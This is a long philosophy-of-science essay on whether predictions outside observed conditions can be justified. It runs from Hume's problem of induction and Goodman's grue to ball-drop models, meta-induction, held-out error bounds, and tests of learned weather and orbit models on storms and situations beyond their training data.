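# Induction and the justification of models that predict unobserved situations

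## Why predictions beyond all observations need justifying

The problem of induction is to say what, if anything, justifies drawing conclusions about things people have not observed from things they have. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave it its classic form in 1739. He wrote about bread that has always nourished and gunpowder that has always exploded. The same problem arises when engineers and scientists use a mathematical model to predict what will happen in conditions nobody has observed, such as a bridge in a stronger storm than any on record or a planet with twice as much carbon dioxide in its air. The model will produce a number even in these cases, and someone has to decide whether to rely on it.

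### A softball from 100 metres

The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) uses balls dropped from a 60 m tower to show why it is difficult to predict unobserved situations. The data are twelve drop times, six for a bowling ball (from every ten metres up to 60) and three each for a basketball and a baseball (from 20, 40 and 60 m). Each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The task is to predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 m, although the data include no drops from above 60 m and none of a softball.

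A model, in the committee's sense, is a representation of some portion of the world in a form that people can readily manipulate. Here it is an equation. Gravity accelerates the ball downwards at a rate $g$, and the air pushes back with a drag force. de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, a study of real balls dropped from a bridge, give the standard formula for that force:

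$$F_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho_{air}\, v^2 A\, C_D$$

Here $\rho_{air}$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed of the ball and $A$ the area of its cross-section. The drag coefficient $C_D$ is a number without units that sums up how the air flows around the ball. Dividing by the mass of a sphere of radius $R$ and density $\rho_{ball}$ gives the ball's acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = g - \tfrac{3}{8}\, C_D\, \frac{\rho_{air}}{\rho_{ball}}\, \frac{v^2}{R}$$

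Large, light balls therefore lose most to the air. Anyone can measure a ball's radius and density. The other two quantities, $g$ and $C_D$, are parameters: they stay fixed while the model runs, and somebody has to supply their values. The committee starts with wide ranges, from 8 to 12 metres per second squared for $g$ and from 0.2 to 2.0 for $C_D$. (Physicists know $g$ far better than that. The committee pretends otherwise because many working models contain constants that nobody has pinned down.)

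The next step is calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits data. Only pairs of $g$ and $C_D$ in a small region fit the twelve drop times well. Running the model with these pairs gives a fairly narrow range of fall times for the softball, and this range is the prediction with its uncertainty.

The procedure comes with two easily confused checks, verification and validation. Verification checks that the computer program solves its equations correctly. A program can pass this check even if the equations are false. Validation compares the model with observation to judge whether it represents the world well enough for a stated use. In a simpler version of the example, with only the bowling ball, the National Research Council committee calibrates the model on drops of up to 50 m, predicts the time for a 60 m drop, and finds that the prediction agrees well with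 the measurement. Even so, the committee concedes that the confidence one should have in the prediction for 100 m is hard to quantify formally. It also holds that anyone who calls a model "validated" must specify the quantity of interest (the number people want from the model), the accuracy, and the conditions covered.

Calibration can also hide a fault in a model. In Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a teaching example for physicists, the measurements are simulated for a ball falling with air resistance, but the model fitted to them leaves air resistance out. The fit compensates by shifting $g$, so the estimate of $g$ is wrong. Adding measurements of velocity and acceleration reduces the uncertainty in the estimate but doesn't correct it. The example's remedy is to add a discrepancy term, which corrects for whatever the model leaves out.

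The band for the softball has a related weakness. It allows for timing error and the remaining doubt about $g$ and $C_D$, but not for the possibility that one value of $C_D$ may not fit all four balls or a fall of 100 m. The experiments in *Drag and lift measurements of solid sports balls in still air* show that drag depends on the roughness of a ball's surface and even on which way its seams face. A chart of radius against density leaves out smoothness, so an engineer might trust the prediction too readily because the softball lies inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls. A cautious user would apply the model only to the tested balls between 10 and 60 m, and would refuse to predict a softball's fall even from 40 m, while a more liberal user would accept any ball inside the triangle. The National Research Council committee writes that how to adjust the prediction and its uncertainty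 for the new height and the new ball is an open question.

### Hume's argument

Even if someone answered the committee's question with a rule for widening the band, one could still ask why that rule should hold for softballs and for falls of more than 60 m. Hume argued that no reasoning can answer a question of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a series of premises, and most replies to Hume work by rejecting one of them.

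In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume begins by dividing all reasoning into two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning deals with relations between ideas. His example is that three times five equals half of thirty, which anyone can discover "by the mere operation of thought". Probable reasoning deals with matters of fact and draws on experience.

The next premise is that every inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on the assumption that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Hume phrased this assumption as "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same", and philosophers call it the Uniformity Principle. In the softball example, the assumption is that whatever law of air resistance governed the twelve drops also governs a different ball in a longer fall.

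A demonstration cannot establish the principle, because it proves only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes its course. One can coherently describe a world in which balls fall normally from 60 m but hang motionless when released from 61 m. As far as anyone knows, that description is false, but it does not contradict itself.

The remaining option is to argue from experience that nature has been uniform so far and that predictions relying on its uniformity have mostly come true. But applying this record to the next case requires assuming that the next case will resemble past ones, which is the Uniformity Principle itself. Hume does not allow an argument for a principle to assume that principle, so the appeal to experience is circular.

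If neither demonstration nor experience can support the Uniformity Principle, and there is no other kind of reasoning, then no argument supports it, and no chain of reasoning leads from the twelve drops to the prediction for the softball. The last premise is that an inference without such a chain is unjustified. Together, these premises imply that the prediction for the softball and every other prediction are unjustified.

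The committee has much more to go on than twelve drops, because it can also use Newton's mechanics and a century or more of work on airflow. In practice, this matters a great deal. But the evidence for mechanics and aerodynamics also consists of observed cases, and extending them to this softball requires the same assumption, so the justification is still circular.

Other objections are stronger. The argument against demonstration shows that nobody can prove that the softball will fall as predicted, but it does not obviously rule out a proof, by pure reasoning, that the softball will probably do so. Some philosophers have tried to construct such proofs. Others reject the last premise and hold that an inference can be justified in some weaker sense without a chain of reasoning behind it. The philosopher of science John Norton starts his reply by denying that all inferences depend on one general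 principle.

Hume did not advise anyone to stop making predictions. He thought that custom leads people to expect heat when they see a flame, and that this instinct may serve them better than slow reasoning would. Scholars disagree about how sceptical he meant to be. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a claim only about the psychology of inference, not about its justification. In either case, custom supports the expectation that the softball will come down, but it gives no guidance on whether the model is accurate to a tenth of a second at 100 m, or at what height one should stop trusting it.

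### Grue, and two curves through the same drops

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that Hume's principle has another defect. The principle is that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, but it does not specify in what respect.

Goodman made the point with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before a chosen future date, say the first day of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. No stone has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same number of observations supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the first generalisation implies that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. The new emerald would resemble the old ones either way, by being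 green or by being grue, so we cannot use the Uniformity Principle to choose between the two predictions.

Most people object that "grue" is a contrived word with a date built into its definition. Goodman replied that speakers who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if observed before 2050, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green", as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise. His own solution was to prefer "green" because it has a long history of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. This picks out the right word, but it relies on a fact about human language, and it is hard to see why emeralds should conform to how people have used words.

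The same problem arises without odd vocabulary. Suppose someone removes half of the committee's difficulty by dropping softballs from the 60 m tower. Penn State gives a softball's diameter as 3.77 inches, or 9.6 cm. For a mass of 190 grams, a $g$ of 9.8 and a drag coefficient of 0.5, the drag model gives the times in the middle column below. The right-hand column uses a different method, which the National Research Council committee also discusses. This method adds a delay proportional to the height, here 0.0063 seconds per metre, to the time the ball would take to fall without air.

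| Height of drop | Drag model | No air, plus a delay proportional to height |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.10 s | 2.15 s |
| 40 m | 3.08 s | 3.11 s |
| 60 m | 3.91 s | 3.88 s |
| 100 m | 5.41 s | 5.15 s |

For drops from 10 m to 60 m, the two curves are never more than 0.05 seconds apart, which is half the standard deviation of a single timing, so a dozen drops would be too few to distinguish them. At 100 m the gap is about a quarter of a second. A better stopwatch would eventually rule out one of the two, but it would leave infinitely many curves that match the drag model exactly up to 60 m and diverge from it above that height. These curves resemble the predicate "grue", except that they change at a height instead of a date.

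The committee trusts the drag model more because the delay has no physical derivation, and a ball that followed it would not settle at the steady speed where drag balances weight. That judgement seems right, but it comes from knowledge about air, and no one could reach it from the drop times alone.

We also can't simply prefer the curve without the bend, because real air produces bends. As a ball speeds up, the layer of air next to its surface eventually turns turbulent, the wake behind it narrows, and the drag coefficient falls steeply. Engineers call this the drag crisis, and de Silva and colleagues warn against trusting their own fitted equations beyond it. In the drag model above, the softball is moving at about 25 metres per second after falling 60 m and 28 after 100 m. If the drag crisis for that ball occurred between those speeds, the bent curve would be correct, and no drop from the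 tower would have shown it.

Real measurements show the same pattern. de Silva and colleagues used videos of balls dropped about 35 m from a bridge in Vancouver and fitted four equations to each ball: constant acceleration, constant acceleration plus a term in $v$, that equation plus a term in $v^2$, and a longer polynomial. For a golf ball and a whiffle ball, the three equations with extra terms matched the measured fall about as closely as the noise in the data allowed. The researchers then extended all four forecasts to 15 seconds, roughly five times the length of the real fall. After six or seven seconds the forecasts had clearly begun to diverge, and the polynomial's predicted height for the golf ball went to minus infinity. The equation with the $v^2$ term failed less severely, but the coefficient of that term had the wrong sign, which cancelled most of the drag and made the golf ball's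 predicted fall too fast.

### Three kinds of unobserved situation

Except in very simple settings, the National Research Council committee found no satisfactory mathematical definition of the line between safe predictions inside the tested region and risky ones outside it. When a problem has many variables, almost any new case lies outside the region that the old cases enclose. It is more useful to ask what is new about the case, and there are three main possibilities.

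A prediction may go beyond the observations by covering a new range. The softball's fall from 100 m involves the same quantity as before, drop time, but at a height greater than any tested. The softball's surface is also outside the tested range, but the model has no variable for roughness, so an engineer who looked only at the model's inputs would not notice this.

A prediction may concern a quantity that has not been measured. Suppose the data are drop times and someone wants the speed at which the softball lands. At 60 m, the two recipes in the table differ by only 0.03 seconds in drop time, but their landing speeds are about 25 and 28 metres per second, a difference of more than 10%. So a model that is well tested on one quantity can be badly wrong about another at the same height. The committee makes the same point about structures: a model's estimate of the average stress in a component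 may be much more certain than its estimate of the maximum stress.

A situation may also differ from those observed because someone has altered the system. Suppose that when old softballs are dropped, the scuffed ones land sooner, perhaps because they were left out in the rain and the water they soaked up made them heavier. Seeing that a ball is scuffed is then a good reason to expect it to fall faster, but sanding a dry ball is not. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an outcome $y$ given that one sees a variable take the value $x$, while $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ when someone intervenes to set the variable to $x$. More drops of the same kind would not be enough to get the second probability from the first. One also needs to know, or to assume, why scuffed balls land sooner.

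These possibilities can occur together. For example, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide is an intervention that also takes the climate outside the range of the instrumental record.

### Five answers

Engineers and scientists still make such predictions, and there are five main accounts of whether and why this is justified. One is that a good enough record of successful predictions is enough to justify a model, whatever its internal workings. Norton argues that each prediction is supported by particular facts about its subject, such as facts about air and spheres, and not by a universal rule of inference. Many who build large simulations argue that they can justify a prediction about an untested whole by testing its parts and joining them with well-established equations. A fourth account is that a result carries over from a tested system to an untested target (the system the prediction is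 about) when the same mechanism, meaning the same parts and steps, produces the effect in both. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, deny that agreement with observation can ever establish a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed. They think these models are mainly useful for helping people think about what may happen.

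## The view that a record of successful predictions is enough

The simplest of the five answers is that a model can be trusted if it has predicted well, even if nobody knows why it works. Whether it contains Newton's laws or a hundred million fitted numbers matters only as far as it affects the accuracy of the predictions.

Weather forecasting is the best current example. Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. A learned weather model is a neural network, a formula with millions of parameters that its makers adjust until it reproduces decades of past weather. They give it no equations of atmospheric physics. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned model called FGN with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each system issues dozens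 of alternative forecasts for a storm, and the system that placed more probability where the storm went scored better. FGN did so on about 90% of the 41 tropical cyclones retained from 2025. A forecaster who declined to use FGN because nobody can fully explain how it works would have issued worse track forecasts for most of those storms.

That is a strong practical case, but it does not answer Hume's question of why a good record should continue. Defenders of the view have mostly responded by changing what they try to prove.

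### Reichenbach's wager

In 1938, the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument that nobody can show an inductive conclusion to be true, or even likely. Reichenbach thought people could still have a reason to use induction, and he compared them to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

His argument concerns frequencies. Suppose an event has happened $m$ times in $n$ trials. The "straight rule" is to posit that the long-run frequency is close to $m/n$, and to revise the posit as more trials come in. If the frequency settles towards a limit, the straight rule will eventually come as close to it as anyone likes. If the frequency never settles, there is no limit to find. So someone who wants to find the limit loses nothing by using the rule.

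But many other rules pass the same test. Suppose a pump has started on 90 of 100 attempts. The straight rule gives an estimate of 90%. Another rule subtracts $50/n$ from the observed frequency, so its estimate is 40%. After 100,000 attempts the two rules differ by only 0.05 percentage points, and both reach the same limit. Reichenbach's argument therefore supports them equally, although their current estimates are very different for someone who has to rely on the pump tomorrow. He replied that the straight rule is simpler to use and carries the smallest risk, but being simpler to use doesn't make its estimate for the pump more likely to be right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics such as Laurence BonJour and Wesley Salmon objected that people make and need predictions in the short run, where the argument allows almost any estimate.

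Reichenbach also compared the user of induction to a man fishing in unknown waters, who may as well cast his net. Marc Lange objected that this assumes the man loses nothing by casting it. An engineer who relies on a bad prediction may lose her bridge, and she usually has other options, such as building a heavier one or not building at all.

Reichenbach also considered a soothsayer who predicts better than any scientist. He answered that people could discover the soothsayer's ability only by checking past predictions, which is itself an induction. His answer suggests applying induction to the predictors' own records, but it doesn't show that scientists using ordinary induction would predict as well as the soothsayer.

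### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed that suggestion since 2008 under the name meta-induction. The user averages the forecasts of every available method, weighting each method by the amount its success rate exceeds the success rate of the averaged forecast. Methods that have done worse than the averaged forecast get no weight.

Suppose that, early on, the combined forecast has a success rate of 0.80 and two forecasters have rates of 0.90 and 0.85. They lead the combined forecast by 0.10 and 0.05, so they receive two thirds and one third of the weight. If they predict 30 mm and 60 mm of rain, the combined forecast is 40 mm.

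Schurz took from machine learning a theorem about this procedure. In the long run its success rate catches up with that of the best available method, whatever the data turn out to be. There is also a limit on how far it can lag in the meantime. With $m$ methods and $n$ predictions so far, and a suitable (convex) way of scoring errors, the shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

With four methods, that is 0.1 after 400 predictions and 0.01 after 40,000. The proof is purely mathematical and doesn't assume the Uniformity Principle. The result holds even in a world whose regularities keep failing, and even if an opponent chooses the data to make the forecaster predict badly. This is an advance on Reichenbach, who had no such result for the short run and could not rule out that another method would do better.

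However, the guarantee is relative to the available methods, so if they are all bad, meta-induction will be about as bad as the least bad of them. The guarantee also concerns an accumulated score, which makes it less useful for predictions outside the tested range. On softballs dropped from up to 60 m, the drag model and the rule with a delay proportional to height would earn similar weights. For a fall of 100 m, meta-induction would then predict about 5.28 seconds, which is halfway between their predictions and wrong if either is right. After enough drops from 100 m, it would give more weight to whichever method was predicting better, but that doesn't help someone who has to make the prediction before the first drop.

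Schurz then argues that meta-induction justifies ordinary induction, because inductive methods have so far been more successful than their rivals. Tom Sterkenburg has replied that this supports ordinary induction for the next prediction at most, and only if its lead is so large that meta-induction gives it nearly all the weight. If another method started to do better, the meta-inductivist would switch to it. Philosophers also disagree about whether a theorem for a finite list of methods is enough, since people can always invent new ones.

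A record of successful predictions can also be described in more than one way. FGN's past forecasts are a record of predicting weather, of predicting cyclones, and of predicting weather in the climate of recent decades. Each description suggests a different range of cases in which FGN should continue to succeed. In *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, Hetzroni similarly argues that Goodman's riddle applies to the methods scientists use to construct theories, because the same past successes fall under many descriptions and some are better guides than others.

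### Methods that could have predicted the data

*A pragmatic justification for predictive methods* (Huegerich 2025) gives the most direct recent defence of relying on a record of successful predictions. Huegerich observes that fitting data is easy but predicting them is hard. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, but a curve drawn after seeing all ten has predicted none of them. Huegerich therefore evaluates predictive methods, meaning complete procedures that take some input and return a prediction, such as "fit the straight line with the smallest squared error". Anyone can test this method by hiding some of the points and predicting them from the others. If ten points lie exactly on a line, there are 100 ways to predict one of them from eight or nine of the rest, and the method gets it right every time.

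Goodman's grue seems to be a counterexample, since a method with a hidden switch date would have passed the same tests. In Huegerich's version, a dumbbell weighs "thrine" pounds, which means 3 pounds until 11 pm and 9 pounds afterwards. He replies that before 11 pm, checking the clock has never changed a prediction, so the success belongs to the shorter method without that step.

Huegerich's rule deals with thrine, but it can also remove something true. A formula for the softball might include the drag crisis. If the crisis begins at a speed the ball reaches only after falling more than 60 m, that part of the formula doesn't affect any prediction for the tower. Under the rule, the drop times then don't support that part, even though the formula needs it to be right at 100 m.

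The argument for continuing to use a successful method resembles Reichenbach's. If a reliable method exists for a given class of predictions, it must have succeeded so far, so a method with the only perfect record is the only known candidate. If no reliable method exists, using that one doesn't reduce one's chances of success. Huegerich's example is an engineer who designs a bridge with Newtonian physics while a colleague objects on astrological grounds. The engineer is right to overrule the colleague because Newtonian physics has a record of making the relevant predictions successfully and astrology doesn't.

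This improves on Reichenbach by picking out one method instead of a family. Huegerich extends it to cases where every method makes errors, preferring the method that gave the highest probabilities to what happened. But it works only if no equally successful method makes a different prediction. If one does, Huegerich says there is no good reason to rely on either and that people should test the cases where the methods disagree. This applies to the two softball rules, which are equally successful so far but make different predictions at 100 m.

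To use the argument, someone must also decide which past predictions belong to the same class as the new one. Huegerich calls this a possible weak point. The proposed remedy is to widen the class, if necessary to everything the person has ever observed, and give more weight to the observations that matter more. But ordinary cases dominate a very wide class, and the dispute is usually about an unusual case.

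### What a held-out test guarantees

Held-out testing comes with an exact guarantee, which shows where the class of predictions matters. Suppose a developer sets aside 1,000 cases, builds a model without looking at them, and finds that the model gets 50 of them wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. The true error rate, which is the chance of error on a new case, might be higher if the 1,000 cases were unusually easy.

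An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how much higher. If the $n$ test cases are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set this to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2.996}{2000}} \approx 0.039$$

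So the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 8.9%. With 10,000 cases and the same observed rate, the bound would be about 6.2%. The calculation is the same whether the model is a physical theory, a neural network or a table of guesses, which is why the result appeals to people who judge models by their record.

The conditions are strict, though. If the developer tries 1,000 models on the same cases and reports the best, which again has an error rate of 5%, a standard correction raises the bound to about 12%. Weather is similar from one day to the next, so 1,000 consecutive days contain much less information than 1,000 independent cases. Above all, new cases must come from the same distribution as the test cases. This condition is a precise, local version of the Uniformity Principle, and the test can't establish it for kinds of cases that it didn't include.

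The bound also applies only to the average error. If one new case in 200 is of a kind that the test didn't include, and the model gets all of these cases wrong, the bound on the overall error rises only from 8.9% to about 9.3%. This proportion is realistic, since cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to Chalumeau and colleagues. A model can therefore do well on a worldwide average and badly on the storms that people most need to know about.

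### Popper without induction

Karl Popper thought that Hume was right and that science could do without inductive support. In his account, scientists put forward bold conjectures and try to refute them. If a theory implies that a ball will land after 3.9 seconds and it lands after 5, the theory is false, and that step is ordinary deduction. Theories that pass such tests are still conjectures, and passing doesn't make them probable.

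Popper's account describes a good deal of scientific practice, and it explains why a severe test is more informative than an easy one. Wesley Salmon objected that people also have to act on predictions. At any time many theories have survived every test, and some contradict each other about the next case. Deduction alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Both softball rules have survived the drops from 60 m, and Popper's account gives an engineer no reason to use one rather than the other for 100 m. Popper did call some theories better "corroborated" than others, meaning that they have stood up to harder tests. But a report on past tests can guide the engineer only if past success is a reason to rely on a theory in future, and that inference is inductive.

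The physicist David Deutsch has tried to close this gap. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the Problem of Induction*, sets out his argument that a good theory explains something, and that removing its predictions about the future would spoil the explanation. For example, a theory of gravity with an exception above 60 m would be a worse explanation of falling balls. One commenter replied that people often need predictions before they have an explanation, as in an epidemic, and that extending a curve then is induction. This seems right. In any case, Deutsch's argument can't help someone who relies on the record alone, because it justifies predictions by the explanation behind them.

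### Storms stronger than any in the data

Researchers can test this view experimentally with learned weather models because they control exactly what data a network is trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with a model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data.

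The data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics roughly marks storms of Category 3 and above, and one below 970 hPa marks Category 5, the strongest class. The team prepared five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random parameters. They then ran the 25 networks on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

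| Version | What the team removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random quarter of the data, but no Category 3–5 storms | About as good as Full |
| noTC | All Category 3–5 tropical cyclones | Far too weak |
| noWP | Category 3–5 cyclones in the Western Pacific | Some skill in that ocean |
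| noNA | Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic | Some skill in that ocean |

Nearly all the Full and Rand networks' forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 had the storm's pressure fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All the noTC networks' forecasts had the storm weaken at first and then stay above 980 hPa for all five days. When the team started the noTC networks from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, the networks forecast that it would weaken towards the intensities in that data. The Rand networks' results rule out the explanation that the noTC networks simply had too little data.

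The ordinary scores are a bigger worry than the failure itself for anyone who relies on records alone. The Full, Rand and noTC networks did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather, cyclone tracks and Category 1 and 2 storms. These records gave a user no reason to prefer one network to another, yet one of the three was useless for predicting the intensity of the worst storms, with no sign of the problem. The reason to expect trouble came from knowing what was in the training data, which is a fact about how the network was made and not part of its score.

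The two networks that were each trained without one ocean's strong storms did better. Each predicted that every storm tested in that ocean would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa, and for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms the noWP network performed about as well as Full. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar physics in the two oceans. The noTC training data also contained many low pressures, from storms outside the tropics, but those storms get their energy differently and didn't help. So the network could apply what it had learned in one place to another where the same process was at work, even though it failed to extend it to stronger storms.

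One detail counts in favour of the record. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air near the ground, the pull of the pressure gradient towards the centre balances two outward effects, one from the curved path of the wind and one from the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a factor for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts of both Full and noTC violated this balance, but Full still predicted the pressures of Category 5 storms fairly well. So within the range of its data, a network can predict one quantity successfully while getting a basic physical relation wrong.

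The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme. The researchers expect other learned models to have the same limitation, because nearly all of them learn the same way, but they didn't test this.

### Dubai's rain and newer models

In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km by 100 km square. The highest value for the area in the training data was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked how the models could do this in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*.

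The researchers found that similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and that the networks had trained on them. To test whether those storms affected the forecast, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The altered model still forecast the winds and pressures correctly, and its global scores barely changed, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm. They conclude that GraphCast had applied what it had learned from other regions rather than extrapolating from weaker rain in Dubai.

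That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment is harder to interpret than the one with cyclones. Capping the rain hides the strong examples, but it also gives the network false ones, in which a lot of moisture arrives and little rain falls. Training on these might spoil a forecast however the network had originally produced it. Deleting the storms and training again from the start avoids the problem, but Sun and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for GraphCast.

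They also found that GraphCast underestimates some extremes within the range of its training data. For five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. They attribute this partly to the fact that neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail. A model can therefore underestimate an extreme event for reasons other than a failure to extrapolate.

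Newer models have reduced some of these errors. In the comparison by Chalumeau and colleagues, FGN placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than the physics-based system, though it still made the peak winds too weak at short and intermediate lead times. Another model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that its tracks give more than a day's advantage over the best global models and that its intensity forecasts beat those of specialised regional models. It has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it. This excellent record shows that learned models do not inherently underestimate strong storms. The improvement came from training on more examples of cyclones, as one would expect if the models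 have difficulty going beyond their examples.

Warmer climates are a harder test for learned weather models. Sun and colleagues cite work by Thomas Rackow and others showing that these models keep fairly robust short-term skill under climate change. But a forecast for the next few days starts from an atmosphere that is already warm, so the network doesn't have to predict how much warming carbon dioxide causes.

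Climate emulators, which are learned models that run for many simulated years, have a more difficult task. Researchers build them partly to generate far more weather than anyone has recorded and so estimate how often rare disasters occur. Sun and colleagues warn that the results may be unreliable for storms stronger than those in the training data. In 2025, they also considered it an open question whether hybrid models such as NeuralGCM, which combine learned components with physical equations, would extrapolate any better.

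Developers can't test a climate emulator on held-out observations of a planet three degrees warmer, because there are none. They can train it on a simulated present and test it on a simulated warmer world. Passing that test shows that the emulator agrees with the simulator, so the reasons for trusting its projections are mostly reasons for trusting the simulator's physics.

### A network that predicts orbits

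People may also use a network to answer a question about a quantity that its record doesn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were nearly perfect on systems outside its training data, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.

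The researchers tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which they had used to simulate the orbits. They trained it further to predict the force on a planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

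A defender of the record can fairly say that it covered positions, not forces, and that the network predicted positions very well. But a defender who says this concedes a good deal, since much of the value of Newton's theory is that its success with orbits gave people reason to trust it about tides and falling bodies.

The result also depends on how the researchers set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the original version divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so neighbouring positions had nothing in common at the start of training. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. They then checked which quantities they could calculate from its internal activity with a simple linear formula.

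A network given only the last two positions encoded the gravitational force almost exactly ($R^2$ about 0.999). A network given 100 positions encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998). In effect, the first network computed something like Newton's force, while the second fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Johannes Kepler had done.

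The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by their record would choose Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this, and it isn't obvious. If a second star passed through the system, the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse, so the ellipse-fitting network would fail. But a network that encodes the pull of one fixed sun would fail too, unless it had also learned how to add the pull of another body.

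### What successful extrapolation would look like

These experiments don't prove that extrapolation without a known mechanism is impossible, and it is fairly clear what test would show that it can succeed. Researchers would delete every strong cyclone from the training data, in all oceans, along with any other storm driven by the same process. They would train several networks from scratch and finalize them before the test. The networks would then have to forecast the deleted storms about as well as networks trained on everything, without wrongly forecasting that weak storms will become strong. The noTC networks would have been an example of successful extrapolation if they had done this.

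A single success might be luck, so it would help to repeat the test in steps, training on storms up to Category 1 to predict Category 2, then on storms up to Category 2 to predict Category 3, and so on. This would produce a record of extrapolations, which is more relevant to the next extrapolation than any number of ordinary forecasts. Huegerich applies the same idea to a small example, where the data cover $x$ from 0 to 3.5 and the goal is to predict up to 5. The test is to hide the values above 2.5 and see which method best predicts them from the rest. A straight line does better than a fourth-degree polynomial, but the data came from a curve that levels off, so a sloping line would still go wrong if extended far enough.

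Success in such a series would show that forecasters can rely on a model beyond its data without knowing a mechanism. It would not show whether the network had captured a mechanism that nobody had yet identified, as the short-memory orbit network partly did. Someone would still have to judge that the next step resembles the earlier ones. A method that used lower softball drops to predict higher ones, and was right every time up to 60 m, could still fail at the next height because of the drag crisis.

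## The view that particular facts, not general rules, justify each prediction

John Norton thinks no general rule can settle whether a new case is relevantly similar to those in a model's record. In his view, scientists settle it with facts about the subject they are studying, such as the composition of a substance or the way air flows around a ball. He sums up this view as "All induction is local" and calls it the material theory of induction.

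### Bismuth and wax

*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) starts with two inferences that have the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists trust the first kind of inference enough that textbooks give an element's melting point from a few measurements, but the second is much less secure. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill had asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation when thousands are sometimes too few. He thought anyone who could answer would have solved the problem of induction.

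Norton's answer is that samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. He calls a fact that justifies an inference in this way its material postulate. The inference about bismuth still carries some risk, because samples of an element are only generally alike. Sulphur, for example, has several forms with different melting points.

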